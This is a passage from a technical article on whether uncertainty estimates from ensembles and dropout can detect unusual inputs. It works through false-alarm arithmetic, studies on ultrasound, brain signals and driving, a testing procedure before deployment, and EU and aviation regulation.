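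Predictive entropy can help in this case, but only near the decision boundary. It is 0.69 nats at (0, 0), 0.37 at (−0.5, 0) and back to its original value of 0.09 at (−1, 0). *Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2018) similarly places on-manifold adversarial inputs near the boundaries between classes. Ambiguous but harmless inputs lie there too, so a threshold low enough to flag the attacks would also flag many harmless inputs. The members may disagree about where the boundary is if there are few training examples near it, so disagreement on the manifold is possible but not reliable.

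On-manifold attacks exist for real images, but the evidence on how important they are is mixed. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, a 2021 paper, approximated the manifold around CIFAR-10 images with flat surfaces and restricted attacks to directions along or off them. The off-manifold changes were much smaller and looked like faint noise, while the on-manifold changes were visually meaningful. For example, to turn an aeroplane into a bird, the on-manifold attack recoloured it and shortened its wings. If such a change alters what a person sees, the new prediction isn't clearly a mistake.

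*Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) found instead that on-manifold attacks succeeded more often than off-manifold ones on real datasets, even against adversarially trained networks. It also proved, for synthetic data, that adversarial training concentrates on off-manifold directions and neglects on-manifold ones. This paper measures how often attacks succeed, while the other measures the distance an attack needs. Both rely on approximations because nobody knows the true manifold of natural images, and a poor approximation can make an off-manifold change look like an on-manifold one.

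An attack that leaves the manifold doesn't always make an ensemble's members disagree either. The attacks by Feng and colleagues could move in any direction, and most of the models still became more certain. One possible reason is that their networks were convolutional, so the first layer received only small patches. A change can take a whole image off the manifold while its patches still vary in directions that the training data constrain. The members would then respond alike. Nobody has tested this explanation. Testing it would require attacking one ensemble with on-manifold and off-manifold changes that reduce accuracy equally, and then comparing the mutual information. The two studies of real images measured only whether the attacks changed the predictions, not whether an ensemble's members disagreed.

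## What does this mean for medicine, driving and other safety-critical uses?

As the crash in Tempe illustrates, a warning prevents harm only if it changes what the system does next. The system can accept the network's prediction, defer the case to a person, or fall back to a safe action such as slowing down. The right choice depends on the time available and the harm a false alarm could do. A hospital can send a doubtful scan to a radiologist and wait for an answer. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 14 metres a second, so it usually has to act alone, and sudden braking can itself cause a collision.

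### How many alarms are real

Suppose that one input in 1,000 is an edge case, and that a detector catches 90% of edge cases but also flags 5% of normal inputs. Out of 100,000 inputs, 100 are edge cases and 99,900 are normal. The detector raises 90 true alarms and 4,995 false ones, so under 2% of its alarms are real. In general, if a fraction π of inputs are edge cases, and the detector flags a fraction *t* of these and a fraction *f* of normal inputs, then

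share of alarms that are real = π*t* / (π*t* + (1 − π)*f*)

The table applies this formula to the same detector and 100,000 inputs.

| Edge cases among the inputs | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 45,000 | 2,500 | 94.7% |
| 1 in 10 | 9,000 | 4,500 | 66.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 900 | 4,950 | 15.4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% |

A test with equal numbers of familiar and unusual inputs corresponds to the first row, so it gives little information about how well a system works when only one input in a thousand is unusual.

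The detector is still useful when few of its alarms are real, because it reduces the share of edge cases among the inputs it accepts from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 9,500. Each true alarm comes with about 55 false ones, so responding to every alarm is worthwhile if the benefit of catching an edge case is more than 55 times the harm of a false alarm. That may well be true if the response is a second look at a scan, but probably not if it is hard braking in traffic.

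A stricter threshold may therefore be better even if it misses more edge cases. A common rule is to choose the threshold with the highest Youden's index, *t* − *f*. The detector above scores 0.85. With a threshold that caught only 60% of edge cases but flagged 0.1% of normal inputs, it would score about 0.60 but raise 60 true alarms and 100 false ones. The first threshold scores higher because Youden's index doesn't account for how rare edge cases are.

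### Ultrasound scans from another hospital

Sarafi, Ganitidis and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative assessment of uncertainty-aware deep learning methods for atherosclerosis risk stratification*, tested Monte Carlo dropout and an ensemble of three networks on ultrasound scans of the carotid arteries, which carry blood to the brain. The networks classified patients as being at high or low cardiovascular risk. The familiar data were 1,378 scans from 689 patients, with 60% used for training and 20% for testing.

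The unusual inputs came from two other datasets. The first had 87 carotid scans from another hospital and was near the training data, because the organ and the classes were the same. The second had 780 breast scans and was far from the training data, and neither class applied to it. All values in the table are AUCs (the same quantity as AUROC).

| Task | Dropout | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Predict risk from familiar scans | 0.595 | 0.649 |
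| The same, after rejecting uncertain scans | 0.647 | 0.755 |
| Find mistakes on familiar scans | 0.593 | 0.751 |
| Predict risk at the other hospital | 0.626 | 0.467 |
| Find mistakes at the other hospital | 0.547 | 0.445 |
| Tell the other hospital's scans from familiar ones | 0.793 | 0.787 |
| Tell breast scans from familiar ones | 0.959 | 0.764 |

Dropout's 0.959 on breast scans is the best result in the table but the least useful, because a hospital could prevent that mix-up by checking which examination the doctor ordered. The other hospital's scans are a more realistic problem. Both methods gave most of these scans higher uncertainty than familiar ones, but the uncertainty scores hardly indicated which predictions on them were wrong. The scores could warn staff that the scans were unusual, but wouldn't help them decide which patients to re-examine.

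The figures for the other hospital are also imprecise. Only 20 of its scans were low-risk, so an AUC near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.07, and the ensemble's 0.467 is consistent with guessing. "High risk" also meant a cardiovascular event at the start of the study or within three years in the training data, but symptoms or an artery more than 70% narrowed at the other hospital.

The study doesn't show that dropout is better than an ensemble at detecting unfamiliar scans, because the two used different networks. The dropout model added three trained layers to a frozen, pre-trained network, while the ensemble fine-tuned three other architectures on the carotid scans. Fine-tuning may have discarded features that distinguish a breast from an artery, but nobody tested this.

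According to the abstract, rejecting uncertain scans improved the ensemble's accuracy by 16.49%. The table of results has no accuracy figures, but the number matches the relative rise in AUC from 0.649 to 0.755, so the improvement is in how well the ensemble ranks patients by risk. The table also leaves out how many patients the ensemble rejected, which a hospital would need to know to judge how much extra work the rejections would create.

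### Unfamiliar movements in brain signals

A motor-imagery brain–computer interface reads electrical signals from the scalp and turns an imagined movement, such as closing the left hand, into a command for a device. If the user does something else, the device should ignore the signal. In *The Challenge of Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Motor Imagery BCIs*, Mulder, Valdenegro-Toro and colleagues (2026) simulated this by training a network on three of a person's imagined movements and testing whether it was more uncertain about the fourth. They repeated the test for each movement and person in three datasets, which had 9, 12 and 62 participants. The unfamiliar signals came from the same person and equipment as the training data, so the test involved a near semantic shift.

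The table gives the median AUROC for detecting the fourth movement.

| Method | BNCI2014 | Schirrmeister2017 | Stieger2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.597 | 0.737 | 0.679 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.542 | 0.580 | 0.686 |
| Softmax | 0.547 | 0.545 | 0.665 |
| Energy | 0.530 | 0.543 | 0.673 |
| Distance to nearest neighbours | 0.538 | 0.499 | 0.632 |
| DDU | 0.519 | 0.504 | 0.489 |
| DUQ | 0.509 | 0.499 | 0.472 |

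Averaged over the datasets, dropout was significantly better than every other method. The ensemble of five networks was not significantly better than a single network's softmax. DUQ and DDU performed close to chance, but the study trained DUQ on top of a frozen network and applied spectral normalisation to only one layer, which isn't quite how their inventors intended the methods to be used.

The networks classified the three familiar movements fairly well, with average AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.96, so poor classification alone can't explain the poor detection. But the two were related, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for dropout in the largest dataset. Detection may therefore work worst for the people whose commands the device misreads most often. Mulder and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty to noise, which makes the network uncertain about familiar movements as well. They recommend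 dropout and ensembles but consider the problem unsolved.

The recordings lie close to a flat subspace with far fewer dimensions than the input, because the researchers kept only frequencies between 7 and 35 hertz. In the first dataset, with 250 measurements per second, the signals could otherwise contain frequencies up to 125 hertz, so the filter suppresses more than three quarters of that range. This geometry can help an ensemble detect inputs that leave the subspace, because the training data don't constrain the weights that act in those directions, and the ensemble's members can disagree there. However, the unfamiliar movement passes through the same filter and stays near the subspace, so those weights can't make the members disagree about it. This explanation is an inference that the study didn't test.

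### Objects on the road

Driving results depend heavily on the benchmark. In the street-scene tests of SupLID, the energy score alone had a false-alarm rate of 4.5% for small obstacles placed on a road. The rate was about nine times as high for the real hazards in Lost and Found, and higher still for unusual objects in varied surroundings, which can themselves be far from the training data. The first two tests both involve unfamiliar objects on the road, so surroundings can't explain the gap between them. A low false-alarm rate on one obstacle test therefore doesn't guarantee a low rate on another.

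Networks that learn from examples of unusual objects can do much better. Udayangani and colleagues report a false-alarm rate of 2.5% on Lost and Found for one such network, RPL. But this is a share of pixels, so in an image of 2,048 by 1,024 pixels, or about 2.1 million in total, RPL would still flag about 50,000 familiar pixels. The car's software has to group the flagged pixels into objects and check whether any are in the car's path before it can determine whether to brake.

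Dropout and ensembles have another problem when the network draws three-dimensional boxes around objects. Each pass produces its own list of boxes, and the system must match the boxes that refer to the same object before it can measure disagreement. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) found this difficult in crowded scenes. Both methods gave mostly overconfident results, and twelve passes were no better than six. These experiments measured the quality of the boxes and their uncertainty, not whether the methods flagged unfamiliar objects. Repeated passes also take computing power that a vehicle may not have, as noted in *Energy-Aware NECO for Single-Pass Pixel-wise Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation* (2026).

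Uncertainty can be more useful before a car is on the road. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) used it to weight a driving model's errors so that they would better predict the model's driving score. The correlation was 0.69 with uncertainty from dropout and 0.80 with uncertainty from an ensemble. Developers can use an ensemble here because the evaluation doesn't have to run in real time, and a false alarm only wastes some of their time.

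### A test before deployment

The evidence suggests the following procedure for anyone who wants to use uncertainty to catch edge cases.

1. **List the expected shifts and the right response to each.** A new scanner calls for a normal prediction if the network can still make one, whereas a disease outside the list of classes calls for a referral. Collect near and far examples of both kinds of shift.
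2. **Test changes along and off the data manifold separately.** The true manifold is unknown, but principal components give a usable approximation for flat directions. Add changes of equal size along the directions in which the training data vary most and least. Then add realistic changes within the familiar range, such as differences in anatomy, because small random changes are almost entirely off-manifold.
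3. **Compare several methods on the same network, each with several random seeds.** Include the softmax probability of a single network, which was hard to beat in several comparisons. Report the range across seeds as well as the average.
4. **Include ambiguous normal inputs.** Without them, a score that confuses ambiguity with unfamiliarity looks better than it is.
5. **Fix the threshold on familiar data, then count the misses.** Report FPR@95 if the system will accept 95% of normal inputs, or the equivalent figure at whatever threshold it will really use. Multiply the error rates by the expected number of inputs to get the daily number of alarms.
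6. **Attack the detector as well as the classifier** if anyone could gain from fooling the system.
7. **Test the response.** Measure how long a person takes to act on an alarm, and whether the fallback action is safe in the situations that trigger it.

Test sets need to be large enough to support claims about a detector's error rates. If a detector catches all *n* independent edge cases in a test, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. Showing that it misses fewer than 1% of edge cases therefore takes about 300 of them with no misses, and showing that it flags fewer than 0.1% of normal inputs takes about 3,000 with no false alarms. These numbers apply to each kind of shift separately, since a detector that catches every breast scan may still miss scans from a new machine.

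A low estimate of intrinsic dimension can't replace any of these steps. The 2022 advice to choose a method based on the data's geometry is at most a reason to include the recommended method in the comparison.

### What rules and standards require

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings (European Commission, *Article 15*). Suggested measures include backup and fail-safe plans. Where appropriate, providers must also take measures to prevent, detect and respond to adversarial examples. Article 15 doesn't mention uncertainty or out-of-distribution inputs, and it sets no minimum detection rate. Providers must declare accuracy in the instructions for use, but not specifically how many unusual inputs the system misses.

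The Act's preamble comes closer to the subject. The version on artificialintelligenceact.eu lists "unexpected situations" among the causes of harmful behaviour, and gives the example of a system that safely interrupts its operation when it detects certain anomalies or leaves predetermined boundaries. A preamble guides how a law is interpreted but doesn't itself create duties.

The robustness duties don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and to 2 August 2028 for those that are high-risk as part of a regulated product. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), by the law firm Cuatrecasas, reports that the regulation was published on 24 July 2026. A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt unless its design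 later changes significantly. The exemption also covers new units of the same model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

The duties also differ between products. Article 15 of the Act applies directly to medical devices whose AI counts as high-risk. The Commission can limit how it applies where medical law already gives equivalent protection, and has until 2 August 2027 to specify those cases. Article 15 doesn't apply directly to road vehicles or aircraft. For aviation, the Commission must instead take the Act's requirements into account when it adopts rules on AI safety components.

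In 2024, the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for road vehicles. The specification, which is not itself a law, covers unsafe vehicle behaviour caused by inadequate AI outputs, design errors or hardware faults. A confident misclassification of an unfamiliar object would be an inadequate output, even if every component worked as designed.

Aviation regulators have looked at unfamiliar inputs more directly. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) studied neural networks with Daedalean, a company that develops them for aircraft. Their research report, *CoDANN II*, is not a binding rule. Its safety assessment has separate sections on out-of-distribution inputs and on estimating and validating uncertainty, and the report also examines in-flight monitoring of a system that detects other aircraft.

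In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the Act. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the proposal covers AI that assists people or works with them, and EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the framework to specific areas of aviation.

EASA's approach depends on defining an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a component is meant to work. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025), a preprint, points out that developers have had little guidance on how to write this definition. Ordinary sensors and records can detect when a condition such as altitude, visibility or the type of medical examination is outside the domain, without using the network. The network's uncertainty is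 more useful for departures that nobody anticipated, but these are also the hardest to include in a test.

### One safeguard among several

Combining uncertainty with another safeguard can help considerably if the two fail on different inputs. Take two detectors that each catch 90% of edge cases and flag 5% of normal inputs, and suppose that their errors are independent. Out of 100,000 inputs with 100 edge cases, they would give these results:

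| Rule | Edge cases caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% |
| Respond if either raises an alarm | 99 | 9,740 | 1.0% |
| Respond only if both do | 81 | 250 | 24% |

A designer could use the first alarm for a cheap precaution, such as slowing slightly, and wait for both before braking hard.

The weak point of this calculation is its assumption that the checks fail independently. Two scores computed from the same network's features will often miss the same inputs. A radar, a check of the patient's records or a person who looks at the original scan is more likely to catch what the network missed. Even these can fail at the same time as the network, as when fog affects both a camera and a human driver.

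Uncertainty is a sensible addition when a false alarm causes little trouble and someone can act on a true one. It is already available from a classifier's outputs, and on the familiar carotid scans it helped to find predictions that deserved a second look. It is a poor basis for taking a greater risk, such as driving faster in fog because no alarm has sounded. If 1 in 1,000 inputs is an edge case and the detector catches 90% of them, an input that raises no alarm has about a 1 in 9,500 chance of being one. If the detector catches only 10% of the edge cases that actually occur, the chance is about 1 in 1,060, hardly better than with no detector.
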